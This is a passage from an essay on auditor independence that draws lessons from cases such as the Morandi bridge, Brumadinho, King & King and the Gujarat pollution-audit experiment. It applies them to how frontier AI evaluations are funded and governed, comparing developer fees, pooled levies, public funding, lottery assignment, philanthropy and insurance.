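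Gianni Mion, who used to run the Benetton family's holding company, Atlantia's largest shareholder, testified in May 2023 that he had heard at a 2010 meeting that the bridge had a design defect. He said he asked who certified that it was safe, and a senior Autostrade manager told him that the company certified it itself. Mion told the court that he was worried but said nothing. Defence lawyers dispute his recollection. If he is right, at least one senior person understood eight years before the collapse that no outside body was checking the bridge.

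Autostrade and SPEA left the criminal case in 2022 by agreeing to pay a total of about €30 million, so the court never tried the facts against the companies. The trial of 59 people, including former managers of both, opened that July. In October 2025 the prosecutors asked for eighteen and a half years in prison for Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's former chief executive, who denies the charges. The court had not given a verdict by the end of that month. Assessing whether the arrangement was sound doesn't require a verdict on whether individuals committed crimes, because the ownership chart was enough to show that the inspector would be judging its own group.

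### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International, which makes Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, announced in 2017 that it would give about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new research foundation, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation was an American nonprofit with its own board. Its president, Derek Yach, had helped create the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The foundation published its bylaws and funding agreement, which were both meant to keep the company out of its decisions.

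Philip Morris International was nonetheless the Foundation's only funder in those years. The Foundation's mission included research on less harmful alternatives to cigarettes, and the company was staking much of its future on one such product, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. The two could therefore agree on most things without the company giving orders. The World Health Organization saw a conflict of interest and announced within weeks that it would not work with the Foundation.

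The Foundation mostly gave grants, but it also funded something close to an audit. The Tobacco Transformation Index ranked the fifteen largest tobacco companies by how far they were moving away from cigarettes. Philip Morris International came second in the first edition, in 2020, and may have deserved to, since it had invested more in alternatives than most of its rivals. But readers who knew who had paid for the ranking had little reason to trust it, so a good score also did less for rivals that had genuinely changed their business.

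Researchers could check the Foundation's independence without a leak. Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone read its certificate of incorporation, bylaws and funding agreement for *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, which *Tobacco Control* published online in 2018. They concluded that the documents did not support the Foundation's claim to be independent. The following year, Legg and colleagues analysed its tax return in *The Lancet*. They found that in 2018 the Foundation had spent about $7.6 million on communications and about $6.5 million on research grants, an odd balance for a scientific body.

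The Foundation replied that its bylaws and the funding agreement barred the company from any influence over its spending or research. The rules were meant to do that, and neither analysis produced an instruction from Philip Morris International to the Foundation. The evidence shows that the Foundation depended on the company, but it doesn't prove the critics' stronger charge that it was a front. The bylaws could stop the company from choosing a grant, but the Foundation still had reason to fear losing its only source of money, and in 2020 the two parties agreed to cut the annual payments by about half. The funding agreement ended in 2023 with a final grant, and the Foundation later changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking.

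### How fronts come to light

| Checker | What joined it to the party it checked | What it signed | What exposed it | What public papers showed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accorp and Gradient (alleged) | A steady flow of clients from Delve, which drafted the reports | Security reports and certificates | A leaked spreadsheet | Doubtful American addresses |
| Friehling & Horowitz | Fees, and family money invested with Madoff | Annual audit opinions | Madoff's collapse | A tiny firm auditing a giant client |
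| SPEA | The same parent company | Bridge inspection reports | A disaster that killed 43 people | Common ownership |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | A single funder | Research grants and a ranking of tobacco companies | Academics reading its documents | The funding and its terms |

The Foundation's case was the only one exposed mainly by published documents. Such documents also gave good reason for doubt in the Madoff and SPEA cases, years before anything went wrong, but few of the people at risk acted on it. Drivers crossing the Morandi bridge could not have been expected to read Atlantia's accounts. Madoff's investors could have looked up his auditor, but most seem to have trusted his reputation or assumed that someone else had checked.

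In the four cases, public documents showed who owned or paid the checker, but not who had decided a particular conclusion. That evidence came from Delve's leaked drafts, Friehling's guilty plea, and the inspection files that Italian police seized after the collapse. The Delve leak suggests an easier check, comparing an auditor's reports on several clients. This would work less well on AI auditors for now, because most have published only a few reports, each on a different kind of test.

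We can't tell from these cases how common fronts are. They came to light because a customer database leaked, a fund ran out of cash, a bridge fell, or a notorious funder attracted scrutiny. Friehling might never have been caught if Madoff's investors had not all wanted their money in the same year.

The known cases are probably also the clumsier ones. A more careful front would not leave the same word out of 259 reports.

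## How payment gives a developer influence over its evaluator

Bernard Madoff paid his accountants up to $14,500 a month, and they approved his accounts every year without auditing them. Many auditors take money from the companies they check and still do honest work, so the fee can't be the whole explanation. In two 1981 papers, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo argued that the threat to an auditor's independence is the profit it expects from keeping the client.

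### Why keeping a client is worth money

The first audit of a company usually costs the most because the auditor has to learn how the business works and the client's staff have to explain it. In later years, the same auditor can do the work for less than a newcomer could, and switching would mean explaining everything again. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than the work costs without losing the client to a cheaper rival. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent. Without it, the auditor's staff could earn as much elsewhere, so the client could not influence the auditor by threatening to switch.

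Audit firms compete for the profitable later years with a client by offering a cheap first audit, sometimes below cost. American regulators worried that this practice, known as "low-balling", made auditors too eager to please. DeAngelo argued instead that only the profit still to come gives a firm a reason to be lenient. The discount itself shouldn't affect what the firm reports, because that money is gone whether or not the client stays.

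Her other paper concerned the size of audit firms. She defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that the auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Discovering it depends mostly on skill, while reporting it depends on independence. A firm with many clients has a stronger reason to report problems, because if one lenient audit came to light, its other clients might leave or insist on lower fees.

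### When leniency pays

A simplified version of the argument gives a condition under which an auditor profits from being lenient:

(chance of renewal after a good report − chance after a bad one) × value of future work > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

The value of future work here means the profit from it, which is less than the fees. The condition leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest even when dishonesty would be more profitable.

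Suppose a developer would renew an auditor's contract 90% of the time after a good report and 40% of the time after a bad one, and that the future work would bring in £1 million of profit. Leniency then raises the chance of renewal by 50 percentage points, which is worth £500,000 in expected profit. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the leniency. The table applies these invented numbers to three firms.

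| Firm | Loss if exposed | Expected loss at a 10% chance | Does leniency pay? | Chance of exposure needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty equal clients | £19 million | £1.9 million | No | About 2.6% |
| One client | £2 million | £200,000 | Yes | 25% |
| Disposable shell | £10,000 | £1,000 | Yes | No chance is high enough |

A firm with 20 clients, each worth £1 million, would lose the other 19 if it were exposed for favouring one of them. A firm with only one client has no others to lose, but exposure would cost its founders £2 million in work they could otherwise have found in the field, so more frequent checks could keep it honest. Checks would not deter a shell company that cost £10,000 to set up and can be replaced within days, because it would come out ahead even if exposure were certain.

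Even the firm with twenty clients can profit from leniency when a decision is ambiguous. In the Larchmere example, the result depended on whether eight late alarms counted as catches. An auditor who counted them could defend that choice if anyone complained, so the chance of a damaging exposure might be only 1%. The expected loss would then fall to £190,000, which is less than the firm would gain by being lenient. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to affect ambiguous decisions like this one well before it leads anyone to invent a result.

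The calculation also assumes that the other 19 clients would leave an auditor known to be lenient, but some might have hired it for that reason. DeAngelo's deposit protects readers only if the clients want reports that readers will believe.

The condition doesn't fit a front, because nobody there is deciding whether to be lenient. A five-year contract that the developer could not cancel would remove the temptation for a dependent auditor, which would have the same income after a good report or a bad one, but the director of a front would still sign whatever the developer sent. Larger fines for the front would not help much either, since the developer could let the company go bankrupt and register another. The developer is the one weighing what it gains from a clean report against what it would lose if people learned that it had written the report itself, so a penalty would have to reach the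 developer, or the individuals who sign, to deter a front.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at an iron mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Brazil required regular declarations that such dams were stable. Vale had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, and the subsidiary signed declarations for this dam in June and September 2018.

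A dam's safety factor is the strength holding it in place divided by the force pushing it towards failure, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of collapse. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of about 1.09 for the case in which the wet waste suddenly starts to behave like a liquid. Specialists advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD accepted the lower figure and signed off on the dam.

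The pressure is unusually well documented. In May 2018, a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably fail the test and that, strictly speaking, they could not then sign. He expected Vale to push them up against a wall, as it always did, and ask whether they would sign anyway. After the collapse, he told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign, and that he had understood the question as pressure to sign or risk losing the contract.

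In January 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 people over the disaster. Both companies have denied wrongdoing, and TÜV SÜD maintains that its declarations were lawful. The email and the police statement show that an engineer saw the problem in advance and believed his firm might lose work over it, but they don't show that the firm signed for that reason. The engineers may have persuaded themselves that 1.09 was enough, although one would expect commercial pressure to affect a technical judgement in this way.

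TÜV SÜD had sales of about €2.5 billion a year, so on DeAngelo's reasoning it had a strong incentive to be strict. But its head office in Munich did not do the calculation, and Vale was probably a much more important client to the engineers in Brazil than to the group as a whole. A firm's total revenue can be a poor guide to the incentives that matter, which are those of the people who make the decision.

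### King & King and the GFG Alliance

The link between fees and bad audits is clearer in a British case. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes it in *Sanctions against King & King and Mr Milankumar Patel* (2026). Between 2018 and 2020, the accounting firm King & King took on more than 140 audits of companies in the GFG Alliance, a group of steel, aluminium and energy companies with a common owner. One partner, Milankumar Patel, signed every report. GFG companies supplied over 30% of King & King's income in its 2020 financial year and over 40% in 2021.

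The FRC examined four of the audits and found breaches in all of them. King & King had failed to recognise that its reliance on GFG was an obvious threat to its objectivity, and had taken a "flawed and artificial approach" to the ethical rules. It had also done poor work on basic matters, such as whether the companies could stay in business. The FRC called these deficiencies "a symptom" of fee dependency. Its decision makes findings only against the auditors, not against any GFG company, so it establishes that King & King was dependent on its client but not that it was a front.

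GFG's companies did not publish combined accounts. Someone who saw only a list of King & King's clients could have counted well over a hundred companies and concluded that none of them mattered much. An assessor therefore has to add up the fees from all the companies with the same owner. An AI auditor could look similarly diversified if it worked for a developer, the developer's cloud subsidiary and a charity the developer funds.

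The penalties also show how hard it is to make leniency unprofitable. King & King was fined £70,000, reduced by a quarter for admissions and early settlement. Patel had to give up £288,684 gained from the breaches and pay a further £37,500. If only money mattered, having to pay £326,184 on a gain of £288,684 would deter only an auditor who thought the chance of exposure was above 88.5%. Patel also received a severe reprimand and a three-year ban from audit work, and he must wait another two years before he can apply to sign audits again. For a working auditor, the ban could easily cost more than the fine, but it would cost the owner of a shell nothing, because the owner could find another signatory.

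### Who pays for AI evaluations

Nobody has complete figures on who pays AI evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides partial figures from 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and how they tested it. The paper identifies which organisation carried out each evaluation cited in the cards and who funded that organisation. Of the 519 evaluations, developers carried out 68% themselves, and others carried out the remaining 166 or so.

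The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from a developer they helped to evaluate. The evaluators' funding came from a small set of donors, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This concentration makes evaluators more dependent on each funder, because an evaluator that offends one has few others to approach.

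The mapping can't show that funding changed any result. It covers only evaluations that developers chose to cite and funding that someone disclosed, so it would miss any secret payments to a front. Counting evaluations also gives the same weight to a quick automated test as to a month of expert work. The 68% is therefore a fair description of what system cards contain, but it only roughly indicates how much developers rely on their own testing.

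Evaluators also have few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that only a few developers took part in outside assessment, all of them voluntarily. An evaluator can hardly become the firm with twenty clients. If it works for four developers and one leaves, it loses a quarter of its clients, and the other three may wonder whether it is difficult to work with. The scarcity of evaluators also gives them some leverage, since a developer that dismissed METR or Apollo Research would struggle to find an equally skilled replacement. But when assessment is voluntary, the developer can also choose to go without an evaluator.

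Laws that require audits remove that last option, though they don't necessarily change who pays. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with it. This creates steady work for auditors and makes each client more valuable, because an auditor that keeps a developer happy can now expect a contract every year.

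OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and some decline it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) promises that no payment depends on the results. This rule is useful because an assessor who finds a serious problem still gets paid for that work. But DeAngelo's argument is about the following year's contract. OpenAI could keep its promise and still invite back only the assessors whose reports it liked.

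### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves much larger sums and ties the two companies together in more ways. Under the partnership Anthropic announced in September 2026, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. The figure is a forecast of each company's spending, not the fee Anthropic pays Accenture.

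Accenture is unlikely to need the money, since its revenue is about $70 billion a year. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would add up to $200 million a year over five years, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. By the measure used to condemn King & King, Accenture is not dependent on Anthropic.

Anthropic and Accenture already had a broader business relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, its programming tool. Dario Amodei called it "our largest ever deployment". They also set up a dedicated Accenture Anthropic Business Group, planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments, and agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture for designing new ones. Accenture now advertises a "ready-made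 bench of Claude experts" and sells a cybersecurity platform launched with Anthropic.

The value of future work should include the evaluator's other business ties to the developer. Suppose Accenture's evaluators found that Claude could not be trusted with confidential bank records. Their report might endanger the evaluation contract, and it would also make it harder for their colleagues to sell Claude to banks. Those sales could well be worth more to Accenture than the evaluation fees. The evaluators could notice this without a threat from anyone at Anthropic.

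Under American rules for financial auditors, an accounting firm may buy a client's products as an ordinary customer, but it isn't independent if it has any other direct business relationship with the client besides its professional services. The rules don't cover AI evaluation. If they did, Accenture's use of Claude Code might be acceptable, but the joint products would almost certainly disqualify the firm.

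Accenture also has reasons to be strict. If it approved a model that then harmed its clients, it would look foolish and could lose many of them. As a very large customer, it can resist pressure from Anthropic better than a small nonprofit could. Faculty, its specialist AI business, leads the evaluation work and has experience with other developers. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) described Faculty as a firm of more than 400 AI specialists that already worked on safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Accenture therefore has incentives to be strict as well as lenient, and no public evidence shows that it has softened a finding or that Anthropic decides what it concludes.

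Accenture will want to earn back the $1 billion it plans to spend on evaluators, but how this could affect its reports is harder to assess. By DeAngelo's reasoning, money already spent shouldn't influence a report, but the profits that justify the spending could. The strength of that influence depends largely on whether Accenture can use the same staff and tools for other developers. A quarrel with Anthropic would be a setback even if it can, but Accenture would lose most of what it had built if the tools worked only with Anthropic's internal systems.

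According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said in the same announcement that funding should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither exists yet. With pooled funding, several developers would pay into a common fund, which someone else could distribute. Experiments with pollution inspectors in India support the general idea. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's size helps it meet the financial part of that standard, at least for fees, but a standard that covered only fees would leave out the joint business.

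### Free computing

Several evaluators, including METR, avoid taking fees from developers but accept free use of the models they test. Testing a model can require an enormous number of tokens, and it would be odd for a charity to pay a developer to find faults in the developer's own model.

DeAngelo's distinction between cost and profit applies to free tokens. If a developer gives an evaluator £300,000 of tokens and the evaluator uses them all to test that developer's model, it has made no profit. Losing the tokens would mean losing the project, but it wouldn't reduce the budget for salaries. If the evaluator uses £200,000 of them on its other research, that £200,000 is a gift. If the developer became annoyed and withdrew the tokens, the evaluator would have to find that money elsewhere or abandon the research. An evaluator could clear up much of the doubt by publishing how many free tokens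 it used and for what.

Even tokens that bring an evaluator no profit can make it somewhat dependent on the developer. Its reputation, and therefore the donations it receives, may depend on early access to the most capable models. The value of that access doesn't appear in any account of its income.

A developer can also invest in an evaluator, as Anthropic did with Goodfire. The investment gives the developer part ownership of the evaluator as well as its goodwill.

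### Donors with stakes in developers

An evaluator funded by donations instead of developer fees may still depend on a donor who owns part of the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the connections between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help create evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures". He used AI extensively to build the map and invites corrections, so each link in it needs checking separately.

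Some links between developers and evaluators are easy to confirm. Anthropic named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, among the investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its public list of grants includes general support for Apollo Research.

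Defenders of these grants can reply that evaluators remain free because the grants aren't tied to findings. General support pays for an organisation's work as a whole rather than for a particular report. The leniency condition supports this reply, provided that the donor would be just as likely to renew the grant after a harsh report as after a mild one. The profit from leniency is then zero, however large the grant. Many of these donors fund evaluators because they are worried about AI, so they might be more likely to renew after a harsh report. That would give the evaluator a reason to exaggerate dangers. This would also be a problem for readers, but it is the opposite of the one Bak-Coleman describes.

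A donor's stake in a developer matters mainly when the evaluator is judging that developer. A donor with shares in Anthropic has no obvious financial reason to want a lenient report on OpenAI, and might profit from a harsh one. Apollo's embedded work at OpenAI is therefore a weaker example of this conflict of interest than the same work at Anthropic would be.

Bak-Coleman expects people to object that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. These donors no longer profit personally, which removes the crudest motive. But the charity might still have less to give away if the developer's value fell, so an evaluator that relied on it could lose funding after a damaging report even if nobody decided to punish it. The effect would probably be small with a large, diversified charity.

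His broader argument is that independence depends partly on how an arrangement looks to outsiders. He quotes METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a staff member's conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". It is fair to ask the same about donors, though the answer could reasonably differ between a donor who supplies 5% of an evaluator's budget and one who supplies 80%. Critics distrusted the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World despite its rules against interference, but its only funder was a tobacco company. If evaluators published the size, length and terms of each grant, readers could judge how closely their funding resembles the foundation's. Readers could also check whether donors renewed the grants of evaluators that criticised companies in which the donors held shares. Regular renewals would be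 much better evidence of freedom than a promise in the grant agreement.

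## What changes when someone else appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor has less reason to please a client that did not choose it and cannot drop it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that measured how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where factories had to buy pollution audits every year. About half of the factories in the experiment no longer picked or paid their auditors.

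### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The rules had some sensible safeguards. Each four-person team needed relevant degrees and could audit at most 15 factories a year, a firm had to leave a client after three years, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for false reports. But factories could shop around, and some paid as little as $200 to $300 for an audit. The average price was about $480, while proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common type, would have cost about $800. Many auditors therefore can't have taken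 all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
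- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. These back-checks showed whether the auditor's figures were right.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the most accurate half $1,050.

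Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

#### What the auditors reported

Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges measured the smoke, 59% of factories were over the limit. The auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Readings in that range would let a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because making up a typical passing reading was cheaper than measuring.

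Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed a factory was within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting probably continued, since its auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked in both systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement. When the researchers compared these firms' readings directly with the back-checks, the result pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be convincing alone.

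#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

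The dirtiest factories made almost all the improvement, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This makes sense because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

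#### What the experiment could not separate

The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each achieved. They have some evidence on the fourth, the bonus for accuracy, because it began a year later. Reported pollution jumped then in the new system but not in the old one. However, every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed then could have contributed.

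Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the factory. If someone checks their work but factories still hire the auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And auditors assigned by lottery will skip tests if the fee doesn't cover the cost of doing them.

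The old system was also a very low starting point. An AI evaluator that already runs its tests honestly has less room to improve than an audit firm that was inventing readings.

Gujarat later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator in 2012 approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecking by academic auditors, but did not introduce them until January 2015. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

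### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Bond ratings provide better evidence about the effect of payment alone. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

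*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A change in the economy is unlikely to explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

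The average increase in S&P's ratings was about a fifth of a category. In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered an issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if fees influenced its judgement.

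*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the increase differently. It argues that a company is more willing to share private information with a rating agency it has a contract with. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings had been too low because S&P lacked such information. The study found that the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults.

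The pattern across bonds doesn't show which explanation is right, because private information may be most useful for judging weaker companies. S&P may also have both learned more about its clients and become somewhat more lenient with them. An AI developer also has a great deal of private information. If it is more open with an auditor it has chosen, having someone else choose the auditor could make the audit more independent but less well informed.

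#### Skill and the new payer's interests

Removing a bad incentive doesn't make an auditor competent. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) makes this argument against proposals to assign rating agencies at random. By 2008, sales of new bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers) had almost stopped, so S&P could earn little by pleasing their issuers. Yet that April, S&P still gave investment-grade ratings to 96 of the 292 bonds on which Lucas and other analysts at the bank UBS expected losses. He concludes that S&P's staff had become bad at judging credit because the company had made money for decades without being good at it. S&P might also have been reluctant to admit that its original ratings were wrong, but random assignment would not have fixed that either.

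A new payer can also introduce a new bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a credit rating agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Some investors want those bonds but face rules that make it costly to hold anything with a low rating. A generous rating helps them get around those rules.

### Ways to pay for AI audits

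In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. People proposing alternatives for AI therefore have few working examples to copy. The table compares who would have formal power under the main options and under an ordinary contract between a developer and an auditor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who can dismiss it | Who sets the budget |
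|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer | Developer and auditor |
| Pooled levy | The fund | The fund | A formula |
| Public funder | A government agency | The agency | Usually the legislature |
| Assignment | A regulator or a lottery | The regulator | The regulator, through a set fee |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund, and the developer chooses whom to admit | Donors can end the money, and the developer can end access | Donors |
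| Insurance | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

If no law requires cooperation, a developer can block any of these arrangements by refusing to let the auditor in. The arrangements differ more in how a cooperating developer could still influence the audit.

#### A pooled levy

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund for AI audits. Each leading developer would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between developers and have a protected way to report interference.

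Under this plan, an assessor that angered one developer could still get work from the fund. But the developers might control the fund together. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the first money. If those members also appointed the nonprofit's board, they could agree on a lax definition of a qualified assessor that suited them all.

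Members could also leave a voluntary fund. If five developers contributed equally and one withdrew after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but the government would have to choose carefully what to base it on. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may record the cost as an operating expense, so under a levy on capital spending it could owe very little while training very large models.

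#### A public funder

A government agency could employ auditors itself or hire them with public money. The developer would then have no fee to withhold, but it could lobby the legislature to cut the agency's budget or the minister to appoint a friendlier director. A multi-year budget would make it harder to punish the agency for one unwelcome report.

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares AI with medicine, where drug companies don't have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough for approval. Companies usually pay for those trials, so the comparison supports having a public agency judge the results more than having it run the tests. If developers kept running most of the tests, the agency would need enough money and skill to repeat some and reject bad ones.

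Governments also have their own interests. A government might prefer a mild report if it relies on the developer's models or wants its country's AI industry to beat foreign rivals, and a harsh one if it dislikes the developer.

Trout (2024) suggests giving the government a financial reason to judge developers' risk accurately. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a public insurance scheme, and the government would charge each one according to its risk. If it charged a dangerous developer too little, the public would be more likely to face a bill later. The incentive would be weaker for the officials setting the charges, who would not pay that bill and might have left office by then. Trout also acknowledges that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe.

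#### Assignment by a regulator or lottery

The developer could still pay for an assigned audit if a regulator set the fee and the developer could not withhold it. The auditor would then gain nothing by being lenient.

Even if a lottery assigns the auditor, the developer could still influence who is in the pool. Suppose the pool has four honest auditors and one front that the developer secretly controls. The developer then has a 20% chance of drawing its own front. If it gets four more fronts into the pool under different owners, its chance rises to 56%. A lottery therefore needs a strict entry test that checks who controls each auditor. The regulator would also have to exclude auditors with known conflicts from particular draws. For example, it could not reasonably assign Goodfire to audit Anthropic, because Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

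Developers would probably want a right to object to an auditor, for instance because its security was poor. This would be reasonable, but a developer that could reject several auditors from a pool of five would almost be choosing its own. Requiring the developer to give the regulator written reasons would make the right harder to abuse.

A regulator could instead choose each auditor itself. This would let it match the auditor's skills to the job, but developers could lobby it over the choice. As a compromise, the regulator could draw lots among the auditors it considered capable of that audit.

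#### Philanthropy

Donations let an evaluator work without asking developers for fees, but donors may have shares in AI companies. AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits, relies on donations. According to Fortune (2026), its funders include Coefficient Giving, an insurer called the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive staff of AI developers, some of whom may still have a financial interest in those developers.

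Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a large system of audits. Even with more money, a developer could still choose which evaluators to admit. Suppose donors fund ten evaluators and a developer admits the three it expects to be most lenient. All three may report exactly what they believe, but the public will see an unusually favourable set of reports, and the developer will have influenced the results without paying the evaluators or editing their work.

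### Should insurers choose the auditors?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, makes the most detailed case for insurance. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) responds to proposals for the government to license private bodies to verify AI safety. Developers would typically choose and pay these bodies, and Weil expects the bodies to compete by being lenient, as rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could punish lenient verifiers only if it had experts who could recognise a bad technical judgement, and lawmakers want private verifiers partly because governments lack such experts.

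Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the danger and could lose the client to a cheaper rival if it exaggerated it. The insurer could hire its own experts or an outside evaluator, monitor the developer throughout the policy, and refuse to renew unless the developer fixed problems. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which it could do without judging an AI model.

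Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want an honest safety mark. But an AI agent might attack a company that had never bought anything from the agent's developer.

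Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to work unless developers are liable for harm. If victims can't win damages from a developer, its insurer faces few claims and has little reason to investigate.

#### Do insurers know enough?

Many insurers are now trying to avoid AI liability. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that most have decided they can't insure it for now, and that the few that offer coverage lack independent evaluations of the models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers don't know how often losses happen or how large they are.

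Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge more when they have little evidence, which would encourage developers to provide better evidence. The nuclear example is weaker than it looks because the 1957 law that created the American system also limited the industry's liability and promised public money for losses above the insured amount.

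Cyber insurance is a more discouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that insurers have mostly assessed clients' security with questionnaires, which miss important technical details. Insurers often set prices by a client's revenue or industry, so clients had little reason to improve their security. Insurers were surprised when ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

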